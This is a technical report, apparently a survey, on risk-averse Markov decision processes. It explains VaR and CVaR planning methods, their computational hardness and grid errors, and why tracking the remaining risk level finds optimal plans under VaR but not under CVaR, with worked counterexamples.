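*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) replaces the search over targets with a series of improvements. The method starts with any policy, computes its VaR, and finds the policy with the lowest probability of a return at or below that value. If this probability is less than α, the new policy has a higher VaR, and the process repeats from there. Otherwise, no policy has a higher VaR than the current one, and the process stops. It must eventually stop because each new policy raises the VaR and there are finitely many possible totals.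 On the tree at level 0.15, the safe plan has a VaR of 9. The gamble plan returns 9 or less with probability only 0.1, so it replaces the safe plan. Its VaR is 10, and every plan returns 10 or less with probability at least 0.6, so the process stops. Xia and Pan define VaR as the lower quantile, which makes no difference here.

Randomising cannot lower the probability of missing a target. *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2011) proves this by treating a randomised policy as a lottery over deterministic ones. The randomised policy's probability of success is an average of the deterministic policies' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Randomising can help, however, when the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit on the probability of missing a target. Suppose the agent on the tree may fall below 9 with probability at most 0.05.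 The gamble plan breaks this limit, and the safe plan meets it with an expected return of 9.5. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at H to decide whether to gamble, it falls below 9 with probability 0.05 and has an expected return of 15.25. Xu and Mannor solve such problems with the same enlarged state and a linear program.

### How many totals there can be

Tracking the running total can make the problem much larger. An agent that collects 10 for each head in a hundred coin flips has only 101 possible totals. If the payment for heads instead starts at 1 and doubles with each flip, every sequence of heads and tails has a different total, so there are 2^100 totals, or about 10^30. Discounting can have the same effect even when the payments are equal. With γ = 0.9, no two sequences of a hundred flips have the same discounted total. In an infinite run, or with rewards from a continuous range,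 the running total y can take infinitely many values.

If every reward is a whole number between −K and K, the total after T steps lies between −TK and TK, so Xu and Mannor's method needs about 2TK copies of each state, one for each possible total. The work is polynomial in T, K and the numbers of states and actions. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial, because its running time is polynomial in K itself but not in the number of digits needed to write K. Adding one digit to every reward makes the table ten times as large. With 100 steps and rewards between −$100 and $100 in whole cents, there are about two million totals per state.

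### Why no exact method is fast in general

Several hardness results suggest that no algorithm can solve the problem efficiently in every case, even if it avoids listing the totals. Xu and Mannor show that reaching a target is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which asks for items with a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. In their MDP, the agent considers the items one by one. Taking an item of weight w earns its value but lets the agent continue only with probability 2^(−w). Otherwise the agent incurs a penalty so large that it can no longer reach the target. If the items it takes have total weight T, it avoids the penalty with probability 2^(−T). The agent can therefore reach a target of V with probability at least 2^(−W) exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution.

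This argument has a gap if probabilities must be written out as ordinary fractions. Writing out 2^(−w) takes about w binary digits, so large weights make the description of the MDP exponentially long. Using only small weights does not close the gap, because the knapsack problem is then easy. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) prove a stronger result that does not depend on a shorthand for probabilities. They ask whether some policy keeps the total of whole-number costs within a budget with at least a given probability, where the costs, budget and probabilities are all written in binary.

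| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| no decisions, no state can recur | PP-complete |
| decisions, no state can recur | PSPACE-complete |
| decisions, states can recur, conditions combining several bounds | EXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Its hardest problems almost certainly take more than polynomial time, and EXP-complete problems provably do. PP contains all of NP, so even computing the odds for a single fixed plan is probably intractable. The first two results hold even with a single budget, and they cover runs with a fixed number of steps, since the same state at different times can be treated as different states. Haase and Kiefer left open the exact complexity for a single budget in a process where states can recur.

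Their proof for PSPACE uses a game in which the agent and chance take turns deciding whether to add a number to a total, and the agent tries to reach an exact sum. An agent that only had to stay within a limit would never add anything, so the construction gives it a reason to add. Each addition brings a small chance, proportional to the number added, that the run ends at once. Ending early helps the agent because a run that reaches its last stage always exceeds the limit. The agent therefore tries to add as much as it can without passing the limit. To do this, it must remember the total, and this need for memory makes the problem so hard. If a rule based on the state alone were always optimal, the problem would belong to a class believed to be smaller than PSPACE.

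Finding the best VaR is equally hard, because a polynomial number of budget questions is enough to locate a quantile by halving an interval. CVaR does not escape either. When returns are whole numbers,

E[(z + 1 − X)⁺] − E[(z − X)⁺] = P[X ≤ z],

so anyone who could quickly compute the expected shortfall of a fixed plan could also quickly compute its threshold probabilities.

### What rounding changes

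The hard cases arise only when rewards have many significant digits, which few applications require. If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, the pseudo-polynomial algorithm is exact and fast enough to be practical. Otherwise, one can round the rewards, and the hardness results do not rule out a good approximation.

Suppose we round every reward down to a multiple of δ and solve the rounded problem exactly. Over T steps, rounding lowers any return by at most Tδ. VaR and CVaR are both monotone, and both fall by exactly c when every outcome falls by c, so no policy's value falls by more than Tδ. The best policy for the rounded problem is therefore within Tδ of the best VaR or CVaR in the original. To stay within 1 of the best value over 100 steps, we can round to multiples of 0.01.

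No such guarantee holds for the probability of reaching a fixed target. Suppose the agent on the tree wants at least 9, and we round rewards down to even numbers. The safe option now appears to give only 8, so the agent gambles, and its true probability of reaching 9 falls from 1 to 0.9. The agent would gamble even if the chance of success were only 1 in 100, and the probability would then fall to 0.505. Xu and Mannor's guarantee therefore allows an error in the target. Their algorithm finds, in time polynomial in 1/ε, a policy that reaches a target V at least as often as any policy reaches V + ε. If many returns lie just above V, the best achievable probability of reaching V can be much higher than that of reaching V + ε.

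### Paying the agent at every step

For infinite discounted runs, the original method has another weakness. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that its recursion contains no rewards:

W(s, y) = γ · min over a of Σ p(s' | s, a) · W(s', (y − r)/γ).

The function W = 0 satisfies this equation. Each application of the recursion shrinks the largest difference between two bounded functions by at least the factor γ, so zero is the only bounded solution. The true W is unbounded, because the shortfall grows without limit as y grows. Bäuerle and Ott obtain the right answer by starting from y⁺, which the discounting leaves unchanged because γ · (y/γ)⁺ = y⁺. They prove convergence only for a class of functions with the right shape for very large and very small y. A program that starts with a table of zeros, as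 is usual, will stay at zero. Any other table with a finite range of y will also converge to zero if larger needs are treated as the largest one listed.

Muni and colleagues solve this by paying the agent at every step for reducing the shortfall. With a remaining need of y, a reward of r earns the payment

y⁺ − (y − r)⁺.

For positive y and r, this is the smaller of the two, so a reward counts only up to the amount still needed. At H with z = 10, the safe option earns 9 and the gamble earns 0.8 · 10 = 8, because only 10 of its 40 count, so the safe option is better. At z = 11.25 both earn 9, which is the same switching point as before.

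Over a whole run, the payments add up to the reduction in the shortfall. The need at the next step is (y − r)/γ, and multiplying its positive part by γ gives (y − r)⁺, so each step's closing shortfall cancels the next step's opening one. Only z⁺ − (z − X)⁺ remains. Maximising the expected sum of payments is therefore the same as minimising the expected shortfall. If U(s, z) is the best expected sum,

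best CVaR = max over z of ( z − z⁺/α + U(start, z)/α ).

On the tree with z = 10, U is 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 9 = 9.5, and the formula gives 10 − 20 + 19 = 9.

A short example from the paper shows when each method assigns rewards. With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0, suppose the environment's rewards are 1, −3, 1 and then 0 forever. The original method assigns 0 at every step, while the new method assigns 0, −1, 1 and then 0. The discounted sum of the new rewards is −0.25, the same as the discounted return, which is 0.25 below the threshold.

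If no reward exceeds R in size, U always lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). U is the only bounded solution of the new recursion, and iterating the recursion from any bounded starting guess converges to U. U stops changing once y passes either end of this same interval, so one can restrict y to the interval and replace any value outside it with the nearest endpoint.

### The error of a grid

A table also needs a finite number of values of y. Muni and colleagues use an evenly spaced grid with step Δ and round y to the grid after each transition. They assume that no reward is positive, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant from every reward. Rounding the need up then gives a lower bound on U, and rounding it down gives an upper bound. Each bound is within γΔ/(1 − γ) of the true value. Since the formula for CVaR divides U by α, the error in CVaR is at most

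γΔ / (α · (1 − γ)).

The true CVaR of the policy from the lower bound is at least the value computed for it. Running the recursion twice, once with each kind of rounding, therefore gives an interval that contains the best CVaR, along with a policy whose CVaR is also in that interval.

The guarantee requires many grid points when the horizon is long or α is small. If rewards are at most 10 in absolute value and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 at level 0.05 takes about 36,000 grid points for each state. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 4 million. But the bound may be too pessimistic for small α. Rounding changes the need by at most Δ per step, and these changes add up to at most γΔ/(1 − γ) after discounting. By the argument for rounded rewards, which has no factor of 1/α, the loss in CVaR should probably also be about that size.

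Muni and colleagues test the method on a 4-by-5 grid where a robot has to reach a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, or −10 in a crater, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a move goes wrong with probability 0.25. They use 5,000 values of y between −110 and 110, spaced 0.044 apart. Returns lie between −100 and 0, and the error is guaranteed to be at most about 8 at level α = 0.05 and about 40 at α = 0.01. Without the factor of 1/α, this limit would be 0.4. In the experiments, the upper and lower bounds approached a reference value, computed with 10,000 values of y, as the spacing between values shrank.

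A single run gave policies for levels from 0.01 to 1, and the researchers tested each policy on 10,000 simulated trips. As the level fell, the worst trips became less bad and the robot entered craters less often. At low levels, the policies had a better CVaR than the policy that maximises expected return. Between levels 0.6 and 0.5, the robot switched from a corridor along the bottom to a longer, safer route.

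They also tested a version that learns from sampled moves, without knowing the transition probabilities. The change in y can be calculated from the reward, so one observed move updates the entries for all 5,000 values of y at once. The larger state therefore does not require proportionally more experience. Under standard conditions on step sizes and exploration, the learned values converge to those of the grid with probability one. In the experiment, they converged after about 50,000 training iterations. The resulting policies closely matched the planned ones except near the switch between routes, where they varied more from run to run.

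With 20 cells, four actions and 5,000 values of y, the table has 400,000 entries, compared with 80 for the expected return. The experiments do not include the original recursion, so they do not measure how much rewards at every step speed up learning. All the experiments use tables. Neural networks, which could take y as a continuous input without a grid, are left to future work.

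## Tracking the remaining risk level for CVaR: why it evaluates plans but does not find the best one

The running total can take millions of values, and its range grows with the rewards and the number of steps. Many researchers therefore preferred to track the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. The agent starts at level α, and each later state gets its own level, which indicates how cautious the agent still has to be there. This method computes CVaR exactly for a fixed plan, but it can fail to find the best one. Researchers relied on it to choose plans for eight years before Hau and colleagues published a counterexample in 2023.

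### An opponent with a budget

In the reweighting form, CVaR is the lowest mean that an imagined opponent can produce by changing the probabilities, as long as no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) describes 1/α as a budget that the opponent spends along each path. At level 0.5 the budget is 2. If the opponent doubles the probability of heads, it cannot make the gamble's bad result at H any more likely. If it multiplies the probability of heads by 0.4, it can multiply the probability of a bad result at H by 5, because 0.4 · 5 = 2.

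The budget left in a state corresponds to a new level. Let p_s be the true probability of state s after the first step, and k_s the factor by which the opponent changes it. The opponent has 1/(αk_s) left to spend in s, which is the budget for CVaR at level αk_s. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, use this idea to decompose CVaR:

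CVaR_α(X) = min over k of Σ p_s · k_s · CVaR_{αk_s}(X | s),

where every k_s lies between 0 and 1/α, and Σ p_s · k_s = 1 so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Hau and colleagues give a simple proof for a fixed plan. Suppose the opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome ω by m(ω), which can be at most 1/α. Let k_s be the average of m over the outcomes in branch s. The branch then becomes k_s times as likely, and the conditional probability of each outcome in it is multiplied by m(ω)/k_s. This factor is at most 1/(αk_s), which is the limit for CVaR at level αk_s. Conversely, any k combined with changes inside the branches that respect these limits gives a permitted m. Once k is fixed, the limits in one branch don't depend on the other branches, so the opponent can minimise the mean in each branch separately. The lowest mean in branch s is CVaR_{αk_s}(X | s), and minimising over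 k gives the formula. A branch with k_s = 0 contributes nothing to the overall mean.

One can repeat this step inside each branch, so CVaR has a backward recursion for a fixed plan. The recursion requires the value of every later state at every risk level.

On the tree with α = 0.5, let h be the level at H. The level at T is then 1 − h, and the new probability of heads is also h. The gamble's CVaR at level h is 0 for h up to 0.2 and 40(h − 0.2)/h above that. The gamble plan's mean is therefore 10 − 10h for h up to 0.2 and 2 + 30h above that. The plan's CVaR is the minimum of this mean, which is 8, at h = 0.2. The safe plan's mean is 10 − h, with a minimum of 9 at h = 1.

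The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the worst fraction α of the plan's outcomes, so the level in a state is the share of that state's probability that belongs to this fraction. H and T each have a probability of 0.5. Under the gamble plan, the worst half of the outcomes consists of 0.1 of probability from H and 0.4 from T, so the levels are 0.2 and 0.8. Under the safe plan, the worst half is all of H, so the levels are 1 and 0. Under both plans, the levels average to the original 0.5.

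Because the risk level changes over time, the decomposition avoids the inconsistency of applying the same level everywhere. *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) also concludes that the risk profile must vary over time.

### From evaluating plans to choosing them

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone turned the decomposition into a planning algorithm. They added the current level λ to the state and let the agent choose the best action for each pair of state and level. For a run with a fixed number of steps, the recursion is

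V(s, λ, t) = max over a of min over k of Σ p(s' | s, a) · k(s') · [ r(s, a, s') + V(s', λ·k(s'), t + 1) ].

The factors k satisfy the same constraints as before, with λ in place of α. With discounting, γ multiplies the last term. To follow the resulting policy, the agent starts at level α. At each step, it looks up the action for its current state and level, then multiplies the level by k(s') when it arrives in s'.

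The level is still continuous, but the same grid between 0 and 1 works for every problem, whatever the unit of reward or the length of the run. Researchers also believed that a single table would give the best policy for every starting level. Godbout and Durand call this a massive advantage over the running-total method, which they say is limited to one starting level. This seems too harsh, since a full table of running totals also works for every starting level.

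### Where the planning step fails

CVaR is the result of the opponent's best reply to a complete plan, so the agent has to commit first. In the recursion, the opponent's treatment of the coin determines the level at H, and the agent then picks the action that suits this level. On the tree, the agent therefore moves second:

| Level at H | Mean under the safe plan | Mean under the gamble plan | Higher of the two |
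|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 9.8 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 0.258 | 9.74 | 9.74 | 9.74 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 9 | 32 | 32 |
| Minimum over all levels | 9 | 8 | 9.74 |

The correct calculation takes the minimum for each plan and then the larger of the two minima, which is 9. The recursion takes the higher mean at each level and then the minimum of those, which is 10 − 8/31 ≈ 9.74. No plan has a CVaR of 9.74. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so

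max over plans of (min over k) ≤ min over k of (max over plans),

and the difference between the two sides is the saddle-point gap. Here it is 0.74.

The agent gains this advantage by reacting to the opponent. If the opponent makes heads likely, the opponent has little budget left for the gamble's bad result, so the agent gambles. If the opponent makes heads unlikely to save its budget for the gamble, the agent plays safe. A real agent has no opponent to react to, because nobody is changing the coin's odds.

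The recursion's policy chooses the safe option at H when the remaining risk level is below 0.258 and the gamble when it is above. The opponent's best choice is exactly 0.258, where both options have a CVaR of 9. The agent's true CVaR is then 9 or 8, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

Randomising does not close the gap, because CVaR treats the agent's own randomness like any other chance event. A policy that gambles with probability 1/31 has a CVaR of 9 − 1/31 ≈ 8.97. It would achieve 9.74 if the opponent could not change the odds of this random choice.

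On the tree, the gap exists only for starting levels α between about 0.129 and 0.629. Outside this range, the same option is best at every level the opponent can produce at H, so it makes no difference who moves first.

The recursion's value is never below the best achievable CVaR, so it is an optimistic bound, which is less useful to a cautious agent than a pessimistic one. It can still show that the returned plan is optimal. If that plan's CVaR, computed separately, equals the recursion's value, no plan can be better.

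The running-total method does not have this problem because it only swaps two maximisations. Tracking the level works for VaR for a similar reason, as the next section explains.

### The published counterexamples

Hau and colleagues' first example has the same shape as the tree. The agent starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability and maximises CVaR at level 0.5. The reward in s2 is 10. In s1, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. Let h be the risk level in s1. The safe plan's mean is then 10 − 10h, and the risky plan's mean is the larger of 10 − 60h and 90h − 50. Each plan's CVaR is its minimum over h, which is 0 for the safe plan and −14 for the risky one, so the best CVaR is 0.

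The recursion instead gives 4, at h = 0.6, where the means of the two plans are equal. Both actions have a CVaR of 0 in s1 at that level, so the result again depends on how the program breaks the tie. If it picks the risky action, the agent follows a plan with a calculated value of 4 but a true CVaR of −14.

A finer grid does not help, because the values 4 and 9.74 come from exact formulas that use no grid. Refining the grid only brings the algorithm closer to the wrong answer.

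In their second example, the recursion chooses a wrong action however it breaks ties. State s2 now pays 200, and s1 offers three actions. The true CVaR of each plan is as follows:

| Action in s1 | CVaR at level 0.25 | CVaR at level 0.5 | CVaR at level 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain: 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| moderate gamble: −100 or 400, equally likely | −100 | 50 | 100 |
| large gamble: −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | −200 | 0 | 133 |

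The moderate gamble is best at level 0.5. But at every level in s1, either the certain 0 or the large gamble has a higher CVaR, so the recursion never chooses the moderate one. It calculates a value of 100 and picks one of the other two actions, both of which have a true CVaR of 0. Hau and colleagues show that changing the payoffs can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that changing the payoffs or the starting probabilities can produce the failure at any level strictly between 0 and 1.

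They suspect the mistake went unnoticed because the decomposition itself is correct and fails only when used to optimise. Their finding contradicts two theorems in the 2015 paper and affects a series of later papers. Silvestr Stanko and Karel Macek proposed a faster version of the algorithm in 2019. Margaret Chapman and colleagues (2019), Rui Ding and Eugene Feinberg (2022), and a 2019 paper by I Ge Jin and colleagues on motion planning for automated vehicles all used the original result unchanged. Marc Rigter and colleagues extended it in 2021, without proof, to problems where the agent is also uncertain about the transition probabilities. Chapman and colleagues had hinted at the problem in 2019 and 2022.

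### Levels that contradict the plan

Godbout and Durand trace the failure to a conflict between levels and actions. In the tree, each action at H leads to a level at which the recursion's policy would choose the other action. If the agent plays safe at H, the outcomes through H make up the worst half of all its outcomes, so the level there is 1, but the policy gambles at level 1. If the agent gambles, the level at H is 0.2, where the policy plays safe.

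In general, a level-dependent policy's calculated value equals its true CVaR exactly when one can assign a level to every history so that three conditions hold for some optimal reweighting of complete paths:

- The level starts at α, and at the end of each path it equals α times the factor by which the reweighting changes that path's probability.
- At every step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the true transition probabilities, equals the current level.
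- At every step, the policy's action for the current state and assigned level is the action that the agent actually takes on that path.

If no assignment meets all three conditions, the calculated value is too high. Godbout and Durand call the excess the CVaR evaluation gap. A policy that ignores the level always meets the third condition, so it has no gap.

In the three-action example, with a starting level of 0.5, the recursion's policy takes the certain 0 in s1 at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble at higher levels. The opponent leaves the level in s1 at 0.5, so the agent takes the certain 0. The worst half of the outcomes is then all of s1, which requires a level of 1 there. The recursion calculates a value of 100, but the policy's true CVaR is 0, so the evaluation gap is 100.

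Another level-dependent policy takes the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 and above, and the certain 0 at lower levels. Its calculated value of 50 is correct and is the best any plan can achieve. The recursion does not select this policy because the other policy's calculated value is higher, though incorrect.

Another obstacle to finding one policy for all starting levels is that the best action can differ even when the state and its remaining level are the same. In the same example, the best action in s1 is the certain 0 at a starting level of 0.25, the moderate gamble at 0.5 and the large gamble at 0.75. In all three cases, s1 contributes 0.25 of probability to the worst fraction and has a probability of 0.5, so its level is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A policy that was optimal for all three starting levels would have to take three different actions in s1 at the same level, which is impossible, so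 no algorithm can find one. Godbout and Durand advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each level of interest.

They leave open whether every plan has a level-dependent version without a gap when the starting level is fixed. The earlier example with state M shows that some plans do not. At level 0.2, the best plan gambles in M after earning nothing and plays safe after earning 10. Each case contributes 0.1 of probability to the plan's worst fifth of outcomes, so the level in M is 0.2 in both, but the plan requires different actions. The level is therefore not enough to choose the action in M, but the running total is. For this problem, the recursion gives 12.55, but the best CVaR is 9.5.

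Another open question is how to detect a gap without evaluating the plan separately. Godbout and Durand suggest comparing all the level-dependent policies that lead to the same behaviour from a given starting level. The calculated value is never below the true value, so if at least one of these policies has no gap, the one with the lowest calculated value has none.

### The same difficulty in a robust decision problem

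In a robust MDP, an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set, and the agent maximises the worst-case expected return. Grand-Clément writes the static CVaR of a fixed policy in this form. Let P⁰ be the true transition probabilities and P the adversary's, which may depend on the whole path so far. The adversary minimises the expected return subject to

Π P(s₀, …, s_t, s_{t+1}) / P⁰(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ≤ 1/α for every path,

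where the product runs over all steps.

This product links the adversary's choices across times and states. For example, its options at H depend on how it has already changed the coin's probabilities. Nested CVaR instead limits each ratio separately, so the Bellman recursion still holds. Robust problems are typically hard to solve when their limits link periods and states. Grand-Clément derives the equivalence only for evaluating a fixed policy, so the equivalence alone does not provide a way to optimise one.

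The level records how much of the product's limit remains. Grand-Clément discusses a related model where the adversary may depart from the expected transition probabilities only a limited number of times. Dynamic programming can solve that model if the state includes the number of past departures and the agent can observe what the adversary has done. Under static CVaR, the adversary is only a way of calculating an average, so a planner that lets actions depend on the adversary's moves gives the agent information that does not exist.

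### A decomposition of EVaR that fails even for a fixed plan

Entropic Value at Risk (EVaR), which a later section covers in detail, is also a worst-case mean. Instead of capping the factor for each outcome, it limits the relative entropy of the whole reweighting to log(1/α). In 2022, Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed splitting its level by the same rule as for CVaR:

EVaR_α(X) = min over k of Σ p_s · k_s · EVaR_{αk_s}(X | s),

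where the new probabilities p_s · k_s may have a relative entropy of at most log(1/α). Levels cannot exceed 1, so the formula also requires every k_s to be at most 1/α.

Hau and colleagues show that this formula can be wrong even when there is nothing to decide. Suppose a fair coin pays 1 or 0, and α = 0.75. The cap on k_s lets the probability of 0 rise from 0.5 to at most 2/3, so the formula gives 1/3, which is the CVaR at this level. EVaR actually limits relative entropy to log(4/3) ≈ 0.288, which lets that probability rise to about 0.86, so the true EVaR is about 0.14.

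Their corrected version lets the opponent choose the level λ_s in each branch separately from k_s:

EVaR_α(X) = inf over k and λ of Σ p_s · k_s · EVaR_{λ_s}(X | s),

subject to Σ p_s · k_s · [ log k_s + log(1/λ_s) ] ≤ log(1/α).

The first logarithm measures the change in the branch's probability, and the second limits the changes inside the branch. Their sum has to stay within log(1/α) only on average over the branches, so the opponent can exceed that limit in one branch by staying below it in another. Ni and Lai's rule sets λ_s = αk_s, which makes the sum exactly log(1/α) in every branch. This is only one of the permitted choices, so the resulting value can be too high but never too low. In the coin example, nothing random remains after the toss, so the opponent sets both levels to 1 and uses the whole allowance to change the coin's probabilities.

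The corrected formula gives the exact EVaR of a fixed plan, but it still minimizes over ways to split the budget. If the agent chooses its actions after the split, the saddle-point gap returns. Hau and colleagues conclude that the formula fails for planning, as the CVaR decomposition does.

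## Tracking the remaining risk level for VaR: why it works

VaR fixes how often a plan may miss its target, and an agent can divide this allowance among the states it might reach. Suppose the agent on the tree wants at least 10 and accepts a 15% chance of getting less. It could allow itself a 20% chance of missing the target from H and a 10% chance from T. Since it reaches each state with probability 0.5, its overall chance of missing is at most 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.15. In the paper that refutes the CVaR recursion, Hau and colleagues prove that the best such division gives the exact VaR:

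VaR_α(X) = max over λ of min over s of VaR_{λ_s}(X | s),

where every λ_s lies between 0 and 1, and Σ p_s · λ_s ≤ α.

Here p_s is the probability of state s and λ_s is the level there. VaR at level 1 counts as infinite, because an agent that is allowed to miss its target every time can set any target. A state with level 1 therefore never determines the minimum, so the agent in effect ignores it.

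CVaR allows essentially the same divisions, since its levels also average to α. But the CVaR formula uses the division with the lowest result, while the VaR formula uses the one with the highest. This is why the method works for choosing plans under VaR but not under CVaR.

### The proof in five steps

The proof starts from the definition of VaR as the highest target z with P[X < z] ≤ α.

1. Split the probability of missing z by state: P[X < z] = Σ p_s · P[X < z | s].
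2. Give each state a limit λ_s that is at least P[X < z | s]. The overall probability is at most α exactly when some set of limits satisfies Σ p_s · λ_s ≤ α, because the limits can equal the probabilities themselves.
3. Instead of looking for the best z and the best limits together, find the best z for each set of limits, and then the best set.
4. With the limits fixed, each state permits every target up to some highest one. A target that suits all the states cannot exceed any of these, so the best common target is the smallest of them.
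5. By definition, the highest target that state s permits is VaR_{λ_s}(X | s).

Some division always attains the maximum, because the upper quantile takes its higher value at the very level where it jumps.

### Two maxima in either order

Finding the best plan adds a maximum over plans in front of the formula:

max over plans of (max over λ of min over s) = max over λ of (max over plans of min over s).

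Swapping the order of two maxima doesn't change the result, so there is no saddle-point gap. Once the levels are fixed, each state is a separate problem, and one plan can take the best action in every state. The agent can therefore choose its action at H using only the level at H.

Under VaR, the agent sets the risk levels itself, so using them to choose actions only means following its own plan, whereas under CVaR it meant reacting to an imaginary opponent.

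On the tree at level 0.15, the levels at H and T can add up to 0.3:

| Level at H | Level at T | Best option at H | VaR at H | VaR at T | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | safe | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | safe | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | gamble | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | gamble | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The highest value in the last column is 10, which is the best VaR. A replanning agent would keep the level at 0.15 in H and abandon its plan. An agent that tracks the remaining risk level uses 0.2 in H instead. At that level the gamble has a VaR of 40, so the agent keeps to its original plan.

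For longer runs, the agent repeats the division at every step:

V(s, λ, t) = max over a and λ' of min over s' of [ r(s, a, s') + V(s', λ'(s'), t + 1) ],

where Σ p(s' | s, a) · λ'(s') ≤ λ. After the last step, V is 0 at levels below 1 and infinite at level 1. Hau and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal among all policies, including randomised ones. It is deterministic and uses the history only through the current level.

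Tracking the remaining risk level is enough for VaR, though not for CVaR, in the example with state M, where the agent earns 0 or 10 and then faces the same choice as at H. At level 0.15, the best plan gambles after earning nothing and plays safe after earning 10, which gives a VaR of 19. One optimal way to divide this level sets it to 0.2 in M after earning nothing and to 0.1 after earning 10, so the agent can tell from the level which option to take.

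### Quantile Markov decision processes

Li, Zhong and Brandeau had already published a recursion of nearly this form in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (2017). They describe the level as a summary of the history, since good results lower it and make the agent more cautious, and poor results raise it.

They find the best division by starting with every level at 0 and repeatedly raising the level of whichever state has the lowest value. On the tree, the values at level 0 are 9 at H and 10 at T. Raising H's level to 0.2 uses 0.1 of the overall level and increases H's value to 40. T now has the lower value, and the only way to increase it is to raise T's level to 1, which ignores all of T's outcomes and uses another 0.5 of the overall level. The best VaR is therefore 9 below level 0.1, 10 from 0.1 up to 0.6, and 40 from 0.6 up.

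A single pass of the recursion gives the best values and policies for every starting risk level. Godbout and Durand showed that this is impossible for policies that track the CVaR level. For discounted problems with an infinite horizon, Li and colleagues prove that repeating the recursion converges to the best values.

Tracking the level does not make the problem any smaller than tracking the running total. The running-total method for VaR lists the lowest probability of missing each target, and the table of levels holds the same information in reverse, as the highest target for each probability. With n states, m actions, N steps and whole-number rewards of size at most K, the work grows like n · m · N · max(K · N, n), which again depends on the size of the rewards. For other rewards, the number of jumps in V can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Li and colleagues suggest rounding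 the rewards, or storing V at perhaps 10,000 evenly spaced levels.

They also argue that VaR is time consistent in a modified sense. If one plan has at least as high a quantile as another at every level in every state tomorrow, then it also does today. This is true, but the condition is weak. A plan with quantiles at least as high at every level is at least as good by any monotone, law-invariant measure, so CVaR also meets the condition. It does not help at H, where the safe option is better below level 0.2 and the gamble is better from 0.2 on.

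### Upper and lower quantiles

Li and colleagues set out to maximise the lower quantile, but Hau and colleagues show that the formula Li and colleagues derived gives the upper quantile. For example, a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has a lower quantile of 0 and an upper quantile of 1 at level 0.5. The condition Σ p_s · λ_s ≤ α lets the agent ignore the outcome 0, because its probability is exactly 0.5, so the formula gives 1. Hau and colleagues correct the formula for the lower quantile by replacing "≤" with "<". The agent can then no longer ignore the outcome 0, and the formula gives 0. This report defines VaR as the upper quantile, so the version with "≤" is correct here.

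The error affects the theorem more than the computation, because Li and colleagues' algorithm assigns each jump to the interval on its left and so returns 0 for the coin. But the choice of quantile can change the plan. On the tree at level 0.1, the gamble plan has an upper quantile of 10 and a lower quantile of 0, while the safe plan has 9 for both. Maximising the upper quantile therefore selects the gamble plan, while maximising the lower quantile selects the safe plan.

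Li and colleagues extend their recursion to a measure they call CVaR, but for rewards their formula averages the best outcomes instead of the worst. This average can be written as a maximum over reweightings, so an agent maximizing it would face no saddle-point gap. The extension therefore does not fix the CVaR recursion for a cautious agent.

### Learning the best VaR from samples

Finding the best division requires the transition probabilities. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, avoid this by drawing the next level at random. Let Q(s, λ, a, t) be the best VaR at level λ after taking action a in state s at time t. Let S' be the next state and U an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Then

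Q(s, λ, a, t) = VaR_λ( r(s, a) + γ · max over a' of Q(S', U, a', t + 1) ).

On the tree, the best VaR at H is 9 at levels below 0.2 and 40 at levels of 0.2 and above, so at a random level it is 9 with probability 0.2 and 40 with probability 0.8. Including the coin toss and the payment of 10 at T gives a lottery that pays 9 with probability 0.1, 10 with probability 0.5 and 40 with probability 0.4. The lottery's VaR at level 0.15 is 10, as before. Taking a quantile of this lottery has the same effect as finding the best division.

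No plan produces this lottery, which combines the safe option's low outcomes with the gamble's high ones. Each of its quantiles can be attained by some plan, but different quantiles can require different plans, so the lottery cannot be used to find the best CVaR. Its worst half averages 9.8, but no plan has a CVaR above 9 at level 0.5.

The agent does not need the transition probabilities to follow the policy either. After each step, it subtracts the reward from its current value and divides the result by γ, the same update that the running-total method uses for the amount still needed. It then looks up the lowest risk level at which the new state's value is at least that result.

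Hau and colleagues learn Q by adapting Q-learning, a standard algorithm that corrects its estimates after each observed move. Ordinary Q-learning minimises squared errors, while their VaR-Q-learning starts from a loss that weights each unit of error by λ when the outcome is above the estimate and by 1 − λ when it is below. The λ-quantile minimises the expected loss. If the lower and upper quantiles differ, every number between them also minimises it, and the estimates may never converge.

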